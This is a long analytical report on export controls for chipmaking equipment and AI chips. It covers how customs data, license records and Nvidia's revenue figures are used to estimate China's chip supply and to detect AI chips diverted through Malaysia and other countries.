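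Such a large shift fits the Committee's account, but there are other explanations. New fabs buy a lot of equipment in their first years whether or not another company has lost access. CXMT could also account for some of the increase. It was a customer of four of the five toolmakers, and the Defense Department added it to its list in January 2025. Any Lam sales to CXMT would therefore count as "restricted later" even if CXMT wasn't replacing another customer.

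Tokyo Electron is a useful comparison because US rules mostly didn't require it to stop selling to listed companies. By the same subtraction, the share of its China revenue from buyers that were restricted later rose from about 23% to 30%, so some of the shift at Lam would probably have happened without the US restrictions. But the rise at Lam was much larger, at 42 percentage points, which suggests that the restrictions did redirect some of its sales. These figures don't show that the new buyers passed machines to the old ones, and the Committee doesn't claim that Lam's sales were illegal.

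Grouping buyers by owner is one way to repair a customer series. A Shenzhen state investment company owns SwaySure, Pengxinxu and a third chipmaker, Pengxinwei, which the United States listed two years before the other two. Treating the three as one buyer would catch purchases that moved between them, but the grouping could be too broad, because a state investor can own companies that have little to do with each other. Grouping by owner can also miss real links. McGuire describes GTX Semiconductor as a "cut out" created to get around restrictions on ICRD, a Chinese chip research center, but gives no source for this.

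### From the figures to the recommendations

The Committee recommends much wider controls, including a China-wide ban on equipment that can handle 300 mm wafers, the size that all advanced fabs and many older ones use. Bloomberg Government's *US Must Engage Dutch on Chip Tool Sales, House China Chair Warns* (2026) reported that the Committee's chairman was still pressing the administration in April 2026 to curb ASML's DUV sales. The conclusions of the Committee's report need more caution than its sales figures, which come from companies that would lose business under such a ban and are therefore unlikely to exaggerate their sales to help the Committee's case.

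The data support the conclusion that foreign toolmakers can make sales that American ones can't. In 2024, ASML sold $2.98 billion of equipment to companies restricted at the time of sale and Tokyo Electron sold $1.23 billion, while the three American toolmakers together sold $786 million. Tokyo Electron's sales are a better guide than the $4.2 billion foreign total to how much business could have switched from American companies, because ASML made about 70% of that total and no American company competes with it in lithography.

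The report says that restricted companies' *share* of ASML's and Tokyo Electron's China revenue grew by 50%. McGuire instead cites it as showing that the two firms' overall China revenue grew by only 50% while their sales to restricted companies more than tripled. If those sales tripled and the share rose by half, total China revenue must have doubled, so much of the increase in sales to restricted companies came from general growth in sales to China.

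The report predicts that without the five companies' equipment, China's production of advanced chips would "grind to a halt". Sales records can't establish this, because they show what Chinese fabs bought but not how long the installed machines would last or how quickly Chinese toolmakers could supply replacements.

Each toolmaker told the Committee that it complied with export controls or had adequate procedures for doing so. In Reuters' *US lawmakers call for broader ban on chipmaking tool sales to China* (2025), the president of Tokyo Electron's American unit said that the industry's China sales had begun to fall in 2025, partly because of new rules, and welcomed more coordination between Washington and Tokyo. The Committee's data for early 2025 also suggest that ASML and Tokyo Electron sold less to restricted companies, but a few months of data aren't enough to tell a lasting drop from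 delayed deliveries.

### What license records could add

License applications can show what companies wanted to sell and what governments allowed. The Committee obtained two toolmakers' applications to sell to SMIC and its affiliates from 2021 to 2024:

| | Applications | Approved | Denied | Returned without action | Pending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First toolmaker | 196 | 110 | 22 | 32 | 32 |
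| Second toolmaker (to September 2024) | 66 | 39 | 5 | 13 | 9 |

The approval rate is 57% of all applications, or 85% of those either approved or denied. Neither figure shows how much equipment SMIC received. One application can cover many affiliates, and a company can obtain a license and never ship the goods. The data also didn't list the items, although the Committee thinks the approved ones were very likely not advanced. Approval rates can also look high if toolmakers don't apply when they expect a refusal.

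A law signed in August 2025 requires the Commerce Department to report export license decisions to Congress every year. Morrison Foerster's *Export Control Transparency Act Signed into Law* (2025) describes the law as a response to congressional concerns about how little the department disclosed. The reports must name the applicant and recipient, describe the item, and give its value and the decision, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Lawyer Exporters Should Weigh Impact of New BIS Licensing Transparency Law* (2025). The first report was due in August 2026.

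The reports go to two congressional committees, not to the public. Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* notes that Congress could already request the same information. The reports also cover only recipients on the Entity List or a separate list of military end users. They would therefore miss a substitute buyer during the period that matters most, before the United States lists it.

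The Dutch government publishes export licenses for goods on the EU's control list, but Reuters reported in *Dutch government excludes most ASML sales to China from 'dual use' export* (2025) that it left out the DUV machines the Netherlands controls under its own rules. The foreign ministry said the figures would be too easy to trace to individual companies. The published data show €253 million of licensed exports to China in 2023, when ASML alone had €7.25 billion of revenue there. In August 2025, the ministry told Nieuwsuur that its monthly license list was complete, including for China. Either the policy had changed or the ministry meant that the list was complete only for goods on the EU list.

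Even a full count of Dutch licenses would be hard to interpret. The ministry granted 740 for "China" in the five years to October 2025, but that figure includes Taiwan, and the ministry won't say how many applications it refused. It also grants global licenses, which can cover many shipments and sometimes name no end user.

Customs data on individual shipments can identify buyers even when there is no license record. *Leading Chip Equipment Maker ASML Sales Linked to Chinese Military* (Sterling, 2025) reports that Nieuwsuur used Chinese import and export data to name several ASML customers, including a subsidiary of a state-owned defense electronics group. According to Techzine's *ASML supplied essential component to military institute in China*, ASML also delivered a DUV machine to a quantum research institute in Shenzhen on February 5, 2024, but Nieuwsuur couldn't determine which model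 it was.

Nieuwsuur assumed in its questions to the ministry that the machine must have had an export license because DUV machines are controlled. But the Dutch rules at the time covered only the more advanced immersion models, so an older machine wouldn't have needed one. ASML said the listed deliveries were only older, generic parts and materials that required no license. Sanne van der Lugt, in *ASML deserved better*, criticizes the broadcast for not identifying the parts or the machines they were for. That is a fair objection to claims about what the buyers could do with the deliveries, but it doesn't undermine the evidence about who received them.

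## Estimating countries' AI chip supplies from customs and sales data

AI chips have no customs codes of their own, unlike most chipmaking equipment, which falls under a handful of codes that cover little else. They cross borders as bare processors, on circuit boards and inside servers, under the same codes as ordinary computer hardware. Two shipments of AI chips worth the same amount can also differ several-fold in computing power. Estimates of a country's supply therefore depend heavily on how researchers identify AI hardware in the trade data and what they assume about its price.

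### Why total chip imports say little

McGuire puts China's semiconductor imports in 2024 at $385 billion, more than its imports of any other good, including oil. Very little of that was AI chips. The H20 was the main AI chip that Nvidia could legally sell to China that year. Analysts estimated that Nvidia shipped about a million H20s for a little over $12 billion, according to a Reuters report cited by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. That is about 3% of the import total. The share was lower if many H20s entered China on boards or in servers, which customs officers don't count as semiconductors.

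AI chips are such a small share of total chip imports that a country can lose its whole supply without the total falling. Suppose a country imports $300 billion of ordinary chips and $10 billion of AI chips. The next year, a ban stops all the AI chips, and the prices of ordinary chips rise by 10%. Total chip imports rise from $310 billion to $330 billion.

Memory prices distorted the value of China's chip trade in much this way in 2026. James (2026), in *China claims chip exports nearly doubled to $177 billion*, reports that the value of China's chip exports rose 96% in the first half of the year, partly because memory prices rose. The average exported chip was worth about a dollar. Chinese importers also buy memory at world prices, so their bill probably rose for the same reason.

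Many of the chips that China imports leave again inside phones and computers, which customs offices don't record as chips. Miller (2025), in *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work?*, estimates the value of the chips that enter the United States inside other goods. He assumes the United States uses about a quarter of the world's chips, or $156 billion worth in 2024, partly because it has about a quarter of the world's GDP. It makes about $68 billion of chips and imports only $40 billion as chips, so around $50 billion must arrive inside other goods. The quarter is a rough assumption, but recorded import shares are clearly a poor guide to how many chips a country uses. In UN data for 2023, the United States accounts for 3% of world chip imports, China for 32% and Hong Kong for 19%.

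The world total for chip exports counts many chips more than once. Miller puts recorded exports at around $800 billion in 2023, although companies sold only $627 billion of chips even in 2024. A chip that goes from Taiwan to Hong Kong and then to Shenzhen counts as two exports, and crossing a border for packaging adds another.

### The codes under which AI chips travel

An AI chip can change its customs code several times between the fab and the data center. Most of the examples below come from *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* (de Soyres, Haag et al., 2026), a note by economists at the US Federal Reserve.

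| HS code | Official scope | AI hardware under this code | What else gets in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8542.31 | Processors and controllers | AI chips traded on their own | Processors for phones, cars and appliances |
| 8471.50 | Processing units of computers | Servers, such as Nvidia's DGX | Ordinary servers |
| 8471.80 | Other units of computers | Boards that hold several AI chips, such as Nvidia's HGX baseboards | Add-on units for ordinary computers |
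| 8473.30 | Parts and accessories of computers | Graphics cards | Parts of laptops and desktop computers |

The processor code is an obvious but poor proxy for AI chips. *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026), from the trade-data platform OEC, uses it and finds $304 billion of world imports in 2023, with Hong Kong taking 20%, China 17% and the United States 5%. American companies were by then buying most of the world's AI chips, so the code must mainly reflect where factories assemble electronics.

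A narrower code doesn't solve the problem. The US tariff schedule has a ten-digit code for graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip that Nvidia sells for AI. De Soyres and colleagues found that US imports under this code were far below what they would expect from TSMC's production for Nvidia. They think this is probably because most GPUs arrive already mounted on cards or in servers.

Customs offices also disagree about which code a board belongs under. The Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom, Accessible Data* gives both countries' monthly records of Taiwan's sales to the United States. Added up, in billions of dollars, they come to:

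| HS code | US record, 2024 | Taiwan's record, 2024 | US record, Jan–July 2025 | Taiwan's record, Jan–July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8471.50 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 27.6 | 19.1 |
| 8471.80 | 6.7 | 31.8 | 8.8 | 32.7 |
| 8473.30 | 25.0 | 6.8 | 23.0 | 9.6 |
| All three | 47.6 | 54.5 | 59.4 | 61.5 |

In 2024 Taiwan and the United States recorded almost the same amount of trade in processing units. But Taiwan recorded nearly five times as much as the United States under "other units", and the United States recorded nearly four times as much as Taiwan under "parts". The two countries probably recorded many of the same boards under different codes. In 2025 their figures for processing units also differed, with the American figure 44% higher than Taiwan's. Their totals for the three codes differ much less, by 13% in 2024 and 3% in 2025.

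Anyone who follows only one code can therefore be wrong about whether trade rose or fell. US imports from Taiwan under 8471.80 fell by 69% between April and May 2025, but imports under the three codes together rose by 22%. OEC measures servers using 8471.80 alone, which leaves out everything importers declare under 8471.50.

Tariffs may give importers new reasons to choose one customs code or description over another. In January 2026 the United States put a 25% duty on a narrow range of advanced chips but exempted imports for American data centers, according to Hsiao's *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (2026). The exemption depends on how the importer will use the goods. If Washington narrows it, some importers may declare the same hardware differently.

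### The Federal Reserve measure

De Soyres and colleagues deal with the disagreement by combining the three customs codes for computers. They leave out the separate codes for laptops and processors because both include too many goods unrelated to AI. By contrast, the World Trade Organization's definition of AI-related goods covers about 100 product lines, from raw silicon to chipmaking equipment.

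Imports under the three codes came to $272 billion worldwide in the first half of 2025, 65% more than a year earlier. This measure could be too high, because the codes include ordinary computer hardware, or too low, because some AI hardware travels under other codes. For example, a bare AI chip on its way to a board maker falls under the processor code, so it doesn't count until it crosses another border on a board or in a server.

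The Federal Reserve data go back to 2022, so we can roughly estimate how much of the trade is ordinary. The figures below are first-half imports in billions of dollars.

| Importer | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | Increase, 2022 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 39.6 | 52.1 | 105.6 | 66.0 |
| China and Hong Kong | 35.2 | 37.1 | 70.9 | 35.7 |
| European Union | 14.2 | 17.5 | 21.8 | 7.6 |
| Mexico | 7.8 | 8.1 | 17.3 | 9.5 |
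| Everyone else | 42.3 | 50.5 | 56.6 | 14.3 |
| World | 139.1 | 165.2 | 272.2 | 133.1 |

The first half of 2022 came before ChatGPT and the rush to build AI data centers, so most of that $139 billion was probably ordinary hardware. If trade in ordinary hardware has stayed at that level, AI hardware made up about $133 billion of the 2025 figure, or just under half. Using the first half of 2023 as the baseline instead, when computer sales had slumped, raises the AI portion to $158 billion, or 58%.

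Mexico's imports more than doubled between 2024 and 2025, but Mexico largely assembles hardware for the American market. When a Mexican factory builds Taiwanese boards into a server and sells it to a data center in Texas, the world total counts the boards twice, first as Mexican imports and then, inside the server, as American imports.

China's monthly figures are harder to explain. Imports by China and Hong Kong jumped from $8.8 billion in February 2025 to $18.7 billion in March, then fell to $9.4 billion by July, slightly below the July 2024 level. De Soyres and colleagues attribute the jump to early buying and the later fall to geopolitical tensions and restrictions on high-tech exports. This is plausible because the H20 came under a license requirement in April, but Epoch AI puts H20 sales for that whole spring quarter at $4.6 billion, less than half of the increase in March alone. Either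 other hardware contributed, or the total counts some servers twice, once when they enter Hong Kong and again when they enter the mainland.

Later data suggest that American imports have kept growing quickly. Hsiao reports that the United States imported $143.2 billion of computer processing units in the first half of 2026. If that figure refers to code 8471.50, as the wording suggests, imports under that one code were worth more than imports under all three codes in the first half of 2025.

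### From imports to supply

Import data include hardware that soon leaves the country again and omit chips that the country makes for itself. Epoch AI tries to correct for both problems with its AI Chip Imports explorer, an open database that combines customs records from around the world with data on domestic production to estimate where AI chips have ended up. Lucio Melito and Isabel Juniewicz introduced the database on October 27, 2026.

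The basic arithmetic for such an estimate is:

*S* = *D* + *M* − *X*

Here *S* is the supply a country keeps, *D* is what it makes, *M* is what it imports and *X* is what it exports, including re-exports. The invented figures below are in thousands of H100e.

| | Made | Imported | Exported | Kept | Share of imports | Share of supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country that makes most chips | 1,000 | 0 | 970 | 30 | 0% | 3% |
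| Country that assembles servers | 0 | 600 | 590 | 10 | 38% | 1% |
| Main buyer | 0 | 890 | 40 | 850 | 56% | 81% |
| Country under export controls | 50 | 60 | 0 | 110 | 4% | 10% |
| Everyone else | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 3% | 5% |

Import shares make the assembling country look like the second-largest user of AI chips, although it keeps almost none of them. They also understate the supply of the country under export controls, because it makes nearly half of its chips itself.

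Subtracting exports works well for the main buyer but badly for the assembler. If exporters in each country declare a tenth of their AI hardware under some unrelated code, the main buyer's estimated supply rises only from 850 to 854, but the assembler's rises from 10 to 69, almost seven times the true figure. Estimates for places like Mexico, Malaysia and Singapore are therefore likely to be much less reliable than those for the United States. Juniewicz notes in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

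Subtracting exports from imports also fails if the figures stay in dollars. If a factory imports $15 billion of boards and exports them all in $20 billion of finished servers, its country appears to have a supply of minus $5 billion. Analysts first have to convert both flows to numbers of chips, using a higher price per chip for servers than for boards.

Adding domestic production risks double counting. Miller notes that many of the chips the United States imports are American chips returning from packaging plants abroad. An analyst who counted these chips as both domestic production and imports would also have to count them as exports when they left the country unpackaged.

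Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which leaves about 18% for all other countries. Chinese production adds only modestly to China's share, since Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading AI chip company, to make less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

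These shares are very different from the shares of dollar imports, as the table shows. Its first three rows use the Federal Reserve data. The third row covers AI supercomputers, which are large groups of AI chips that work together. Epoch AI catalogs them one by one from public information.

| Measure | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imports under three computer codes, first half of 2025 | 39% | 26%, with Hong Kong | 35% |
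| Increase in those imports since the first half of 2022 | 50% | 27%, with Hong Kong | 24% |
| Computing power of known AI supercomputers, July 2025 | 69% | 18% | 14% |
| AI Chip Imports explorer, since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | about 18% |

Subtracting the 2022 baseline brings the American share closer to Epoch AI's estimate but leaves China's almost unchanged. China assembles many of the world's ordinary computers, so some of the growth in its imports may be parts that it re-exported in finished goods. Some hardware shipped through Hong Kong may also be counted twice. The AI hardware that stayed in China was mostly less powerful for its price, because export controls limited what China could buy.

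The supercomputer row uses a completely different method, so its rough agreement on the American share is reassuring. But the catalog covers only an estimated 10–20% of the world's capacity, and the Federal Reserve economists treat its Chinese figure as a minimum. Its shares also depend on the version of the data. An earlier analysis, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), gives the United States about 75% and China 15%. In the July 2025 data, the European Union has about 4% and all remaining countries about 10%, which suggests roughly how the explorer's 18% might divide.

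Company sales provide another check on the estimate for China. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* uses estimated sales by chip designers to estimate that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. That excludes smuggled chips, which would add about 3 percentage points by Epoch AI's very uncertain central estimate. The total of about 8% is close to the 10% from customs data. The two figures needn't match, because they cover different periods and the sales-based figure measures what Chinese companies own, while the customs figure measures what is in China.

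A third approach is to estimate how much computing power Chinese AI companies must be using. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* pairs a count of the chips China has obtained by every route with an estimate of what its companies need to train their models and serve their users. That estimate can include chips missing from both customs records and sales figures, but it doesn't show whether they are in China or abroad.

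### From dollars to computing power

Epoch AI defines an H100e by the number of 8-bit calculations a chip can perform per second, without counting the extra speed that some chips gain by skipping zeros. To convert a trade value into H100e, an analyst needs the price of a chip and its speed relative to an H100:

*C* = (*V* / *p*) × *h*

*C* is computing power in H100e, *V* is the value of the shipment, *p* is the price per chip and *h* is the number of H100e per chip.

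According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), China imported almost $18 billion of H20s between their introduction in 2024 and the ban in April 2025, and these chips provided about 220,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). That is roughly 12,000 H100e per billion dollars. At around $12,000 each, $18 billion buys 1.5 million chips, so each H20 provides about 0.15 H100e.

The same report estimates that a billion dollars of chips smuggled into China in mid-2025 provided about 44,000 H100e, or 3.6 times as much for the money. The shipment contained only about 24,000 chips, but 55% were B200s, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. If the other chips provided one H100e each, each B200 provided about 2.5.

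The billion dollars is also what buyers in China paid, and Epoch AI thinks resale prices can be 1.5 to 2 times what server makers charge. At server makers' prices, the same chips would have cost $500–670 million, and a billion dollars would have bought 66,000–88,000 H100e. So a dollar spent on this mix outside China may have bought five to seven times as much computing power as a dollar spent legally on H20s.

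Other batches in the report, some from cases that prosecutors or journalists have alleged but nobody has proved, fit the pattern:

| Chips | Value | H100e | H100e per $1 billion | Price used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20s that China imported legally | almost $18 billion | 220,000 | 12,000 | Nvidia's sales |
| H100s | $140 million | 5,600 | 40,000 | Server maker's |
| Mix with 55% B200s | $1 billion | 44,000 | 44,000 | Resale in China |
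| Mix with 50% B200s | $2.5 billion | 141,000 | 56,000 | Server maker's |
| Mix with 80% B200s | $1.7 billion | 111,000 | 65,000 | Server maker's |

No single rate for converting dollars into computing power would work for both China and the United States. Applying the rate of 56,000 H100e per $1 billion to China's $18 billion of H20s would give an estimate of about a million H100e, which is more than four times too high.

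The conversion also depends on what the price includes. Epoch AI finds that H100 servers generally sell for about $35,000 per chip, while Nvidia's revenue is around $25,000 per chip. The difference covers other components and the server maker's margin. A billion dollars of Nvidia's revenue therefore represents about 40,000 H100s, but a billion dollars of H100 servers in customs data represents only about 29,000.

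When the chip models on sale change, spending on imports and the computing power they provide can move in opposite directions. The H200, which US companies may now sell to China under license, has more memory than the H100 but calculates at about the same speed. Suppose Chinese companies spend $10 billion on H20s one year and $4 billion on H200s the next, with each H200 priced at about $25,600, Epoch AI's central estimate for 2025. Spending falls by 60%, but the computing power bought rises from about 122,000 to 156,000 H100e.

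The roughly 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong would provide nearly three times as much computing power as all the H20s China imported before the ban. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites Reuters reports that several large Chinese internet companies had each already obtained roughly 10,000 H200s by November 2026. A series that combines China with Hong Kong, like the Federal Reserve's, would count the waiting chips as Chinese imports before anyone in mainland China could use them.

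H100e can be misleading because running a finished AI model often depends more on memory and the links between chips than on calculation speed. The H20, for example, is slow at calculation but has fast memory, so it is more useful for running models than its rating of 0.15 H100e suggests. In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced an index that accounts for memory and links. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year by that index, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. A country's share could also differ between the two measures.

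### From Nvidia's revenue to chip counts

Company accounts avoid the problem of customs codes, because Nvidia reports revenue from AI hardware separately from its gaming chips. Epoch AI uses this revenue to estimate how many chips of each model the company has sold. It starts with Nvidia's "compute" revenue, which leaves out most networking equipment, and subtracts a few percent for software and cloud services. It then splits each quarter's revenue among models, based on what Nvidia's executives told investors, and divides each model's revenue by an estimated average price.

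Nvidia's revenue gives an estimate of how many H20 chips it sold. Its compute revenue was $102.3 billion in the fiscal year from February 2024 to January 2025, and the H20 made up about 13% of that, or $13.3 billion. At about $12,200 each, that is 1.1 million chips, close to the million that analysts estimated for Reuters. Adding the $4.6 billion of H20 sales in the following quarter gives $17.9 billion, which matches the "almost $18 billion" in Epoch AI's smuggling report.

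The price is less certain than the revenue. Epoch AI allows for an H20 price of $10,000 to $15,000 in 2024, so $13.3 billion in revenue could represent about 890,000 to 1.3 million chips.

Outsiders have had one good opportunity to check the method against Nvidia's own figures. In late 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed that the company had shipped four million Hopper chips (the generation that includes the H100 and H200) and three million Blackwell chips outside China. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Its combined count is only about 2% too low, but it underestimates the number of Blackwell chips, which are more powerful. If a Blackwell chip provides 2.5 H100e, the model's total computing power is about 7% below what Huang's figures imply, a small error compared with the uncertainty about which countries the chips went to.

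### Nvidia's revenue by country

A toolmaker's accounts assign a sale to the place where the customer's fab is. Nvidia's accounts for fiscal 2025, which ended in January 2025, instead used the address to which it sent the bill. Singapore came second only to the United States:

| Billing location | Revenue ($bn) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.3 | 47% |
| Singapore | 23.7 | 18% |
| Taiwan | 20.6 | 16% |
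| China, including Hong Kong | 17.1 | 13% |
| Other countries | 7.9 | 6% |

Singapore doesn't have nearly enough data centers to use that many chips, and some observers suspected that many of them were going to China. Nvidia said in its annual report that customers used Singapore to centralize their invoicing and that it almost always shipped the products elsewhere. Shipments to Singapore made up less than 2% of its revenue, or at most $2.6 billion. In August 2025, Nvidia's chief financial officer said that American customers accounted for over 99% of the data center compute revenue billed to Singapore in the latest quarter.

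Nvidia's explanation accounts for the $23.7 billion without any smuggling, but it doesn't rule smuggling out. Nvidia knows where it ships its products and whom it bills, but it may not know where a server goes after an assembler or reseller sells it. Sales are so large that if even 1% were smuggled, that would be a lot of chips.

Suppose an American cloud company pays for AI chips through its Singapore office. Nvidia ships them to an assembler in Taiwan, which builds them into servers for the cloud company's data center in Malaysia. The country that gets the sale depends on the rule:

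| Rule | Country shown |
|---|---|
| Where Nvidia sends the bill | Singapore |
| Where Nvidia ships the chips | Taiwan |
| Where the customer has its headquarters | United States |
| Where the customer uses the chips | Malaysia |

Nvidia reportedly changed how it assigns sales to countries around mid-2025, which moved most of its Singapore sales into the American figure, as would be expected if it switched from billing address to customer headquarters. The drop in Singapore's figure therefore isn't evidence that shipments there fell, and the rise in the American figure partly reflects the new method. A longer series requires earlier figures that Nvidia has restated using the new method, because combining the old and new figures would create a false shift from Singapore to the United States.

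Assigning sales by the buyer's headquarters gives a better idea of who is buying chips but a worse idea of where the chips are. American companies' data centers abroad would count as American, and a Chinese company's data center in Malaysia would count as Chinese. Neither headquarters nor billing address would expose a Singapore company that bought chips openly and sent them on to China, because both would be in Singapore.

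## Using trade records to detect diverted AI chips

Diversion moves a controlled good from its declared buyer or destination to a forbidden one. Smugglers have no reason to report it, so researchers infer it from evidence such as sudden jumps in trade, mismatches between two countries' records, shipping documents and criminal cases. Most of this work concerns Nvidia chips that reached China through Southeast Asia, particularly Malaysia.

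### The surge in shipments to Malaysia

Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025, up from $402 million a year earlier and $3.4 million in March 2023. Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366% chip shipment surge to Malaysia*, which reported these Taiwanese government figures, notes that exports began rising sharply in December 2023, soon after the United States tightened its chip rules. The timing raised suspicions that the systems were being sent on to China. Malaysia's trade minister said in March 2025 that the United States wanted his country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips it received, according to Fortune (2025).

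The figures cover all of heading 8471, which includes laptops as well as AI servers. Demand for laptops doesn't grow almost fivefold in a year, so most of the increase was probably servers. It is much harder to tell whether the servers stayed in Malaysia.

The servers may well have been installed in Malaysia, which was building data centers quickly. The Diplomat's *Can Malaysia Avoid Becoming a Loophole in the Global AI Ecosystem* (2025) put the country's capacity at 1.3 gigawatts, with another 3 gigawatts under development. If the entire $1.87 billion had been spent on H100 servers at $35,000 per chip, it would have bought about 53,000 chips. Assuming each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, they would draw about 80 megawatts, or 6% of Malaysia's existing capacity. A full year of shipments at that rate would need almost a gigawatt. That is within the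 planned expansion, so power capacity doesn't rule out that the servers stayed in Malaysia. It doesn't confirm it either, since existing data centers were presumably full of other equipment and new ones take time to open.

Companies also had reason to import chips before May 15, 2025, when the AI Diffusion Rule was due to take effect, whether for Malaysian data centers or for resale. TrendForce reported that shipments rose further in April, to $2.74 billion, and that the final destination of the processors was unclear.

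A surge in server imports can therefore help investigators decide where to look, but it doesn't establish that chips were diverted. Surges may become more informative if data center construction slows. In November 2026, bankers said that about half of the financing deals for upcoming Malaysian data centers had stalled (Teoh 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). If server imports stayed high long after construction stopped, data centers would account for a shrinking share of them.

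### The gap in the server records

Malaysian and Chinese records cover the second leg of the journey directly. In 2024–25, China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia, $3.2 billion more than the $0.6 billion Malaysia recorded sending to China. Juniewicz, writing for Epoch AI in September 2026, describes the gap as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

Smuggling would produce a gap in this direction because an honest declaration is riskier for the exporter than for the importer. An exporter in Malaysia who declares a restricted server may alert officials, especially since Malaysia began requiring permits for shipments of US-origin AI chips in 2025. The importer in China faces less risk because, as Epoch AI notes, selling chips under US export controls is not illegal there. The Chinese record would therefore probably be more accurate.

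Two seizures show how Malaysian export figures can miss servers. In June 2026, customs officers at Kuala Lumpur's airport found 72 servers in a shipment worth about $13 million that was declared as computer parts. It was waiting in a free-trade zone to leave for another Asian country (The Next Web, *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export*, 2026). Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes the other seizure, of servers declared as electric components. Malaysian officials didn't name China as the destination in the June case, but if a shipment like this had reached China and the importer had declared it correctly, it would have added to the gap.

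Several ordinary causes could also produce the gap, and each should leave traces in other records:

| Possible cause | What analysts should find elsewhere |
|---|---|
| Legal servers travel through Singapore or Hong Kong | Large re-exports of Malaysian servers from those ports to China |
| The two countries use different customs codes | Malaysian exports of boards and parts that exceed China's recorded imports |
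| Goods arrive after the end of the year | A gap that reverses the next year |
| Import values include freight and insurance | A gap of a few percent |
| Exporters hide or misdescribe servers | No matching legal exports of servers, and high values per server in China's records |

Late arrivals and freight can't explain much of a two-year gap this large.

Indirect routes are a more serious possibility. China's 2023 imports of Malaysian chipmaking equipment were 2.9 times what Malaysia reported sending, probably in large part because of indirect shipping. If Malaysia's reported server exports to China were understated by the same ratio, the $0.6 billion it reported would correspond to $1.7 billion of Chinese imports, leaving $2.1 billion unexplained. This estimate is rough, because servers and chipmaking equipment may take different routes.

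Customs codes could matter even more. In 2024, Taiwanese and American records under a single computer code differed by a factor of nearly five, but most of that gap disappeared when three codes were added together. The Malaysian gap is only somewhat larger, at a little over six times. It would be much stronger evidence of diversion if it remained after codes were combined in the same way.

The country field also affects what the $3.8 billion covers. If the field shows the country of origin, as China's standard statistics do, the figure should consist of servers made in Malaysia, and Taiwanese servers that passed through Malaysia would appear under Taiwan. If the field shows the country of dispatch, the figure includes both. An origin-based gap would therefore miss much of the transit trade that most people mean by smuggling through Malaysia.

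If the whole $3.2 billion was smuggled AI servers, they would represent roughly 90,000 H100e if they held only H100s, or 180,000 if about half of the chips were B200s. Malaysia's own records could partly settle whether the servers were smuggled. Alhadjri and Zain (2026), in *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*, report that the government has promised to review AI chip shipments with help from customs and enforcement agencies.

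### What the price of a server can add

In the SemiAnalysis article *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) make the same kind of comparison for Taiwan and find a far larger mismatch, with China recording 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending to China. They attribute this to China recording servers by origin and Taiwan recording them by destination.

Legal sales through other countries would produce the same kind of mismatch. The 75-fold ratio shows that most Taiwanese servers take an indirect route, but not how many of them were sold illegally.

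The average price is more useful, because AI servers cost far more than ordinary ones. Nanos and colleagues calculate that servers reaching China through Malaysia and Indonesia were worth $350,000–450,000 each, and the average rose steeply in 2026. Epoch AI prices an H100 server with eight chips at about $280,000, and servers with newer chips cost more.

The mix of goods hardly matters here, although changes in it can make unit values misleading. If an ordinary server costs $15,000 and an AI server $500,000, an average of $400,000 would mean that AI servers made up 79% of the machines and 99% of the value. If importers instead declare a whole $3.5 million rack of AI chips as one unit, and nine ordinary servers arrive for each rack, the average would be about $360,000 and the racks would still account for 96% of the value. In both cases, nearly all the money went on AI hardware, though probably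 not on H20s, since eight of those cost only about $100,000.

Nanos and colleagues use public trade statistics to put the value of this trade in 2026 at about $11 billion or more. They also think that re-exports from the United States are the largest source of Nvidia chips in China. These re-exports also include the H200s that Washington now licenses for China, which an analyst without license records could mistake for diverted chips.

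SemiAnalysis also estimates, partly from private data, that restricted Nvidia chips with a total power draw of more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. At 1.5 kilowatts each, that would be about a million chips. SemiAnalysis infers this because far more chips leave the factories than data centers outside China appear to have installed. This method could detect smuggling routes that bilateral comparisons miss, but if the researchers overlook a data center outside China, they count its chips as smuggled.

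Smugglers also use other routes. Morales (2026), in *64 Nvidia B300 servers routed through Japan for smuggling into China*, cites Taiwanese indictments that describe smugglers sending 64 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips through Japan. The authorities intercepted 56 of them. Comparing Malaysian and Chinese statistics would not have revealed any of the 64.

### Shipments that name the chip

Shipping records can identify a restricted chip directly, so researchers don't have to infer its presence from the price. C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched Southeast Asian trade data for such records. It found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong or mainland China between 2023 and 2025 (C4ADS, 2026).

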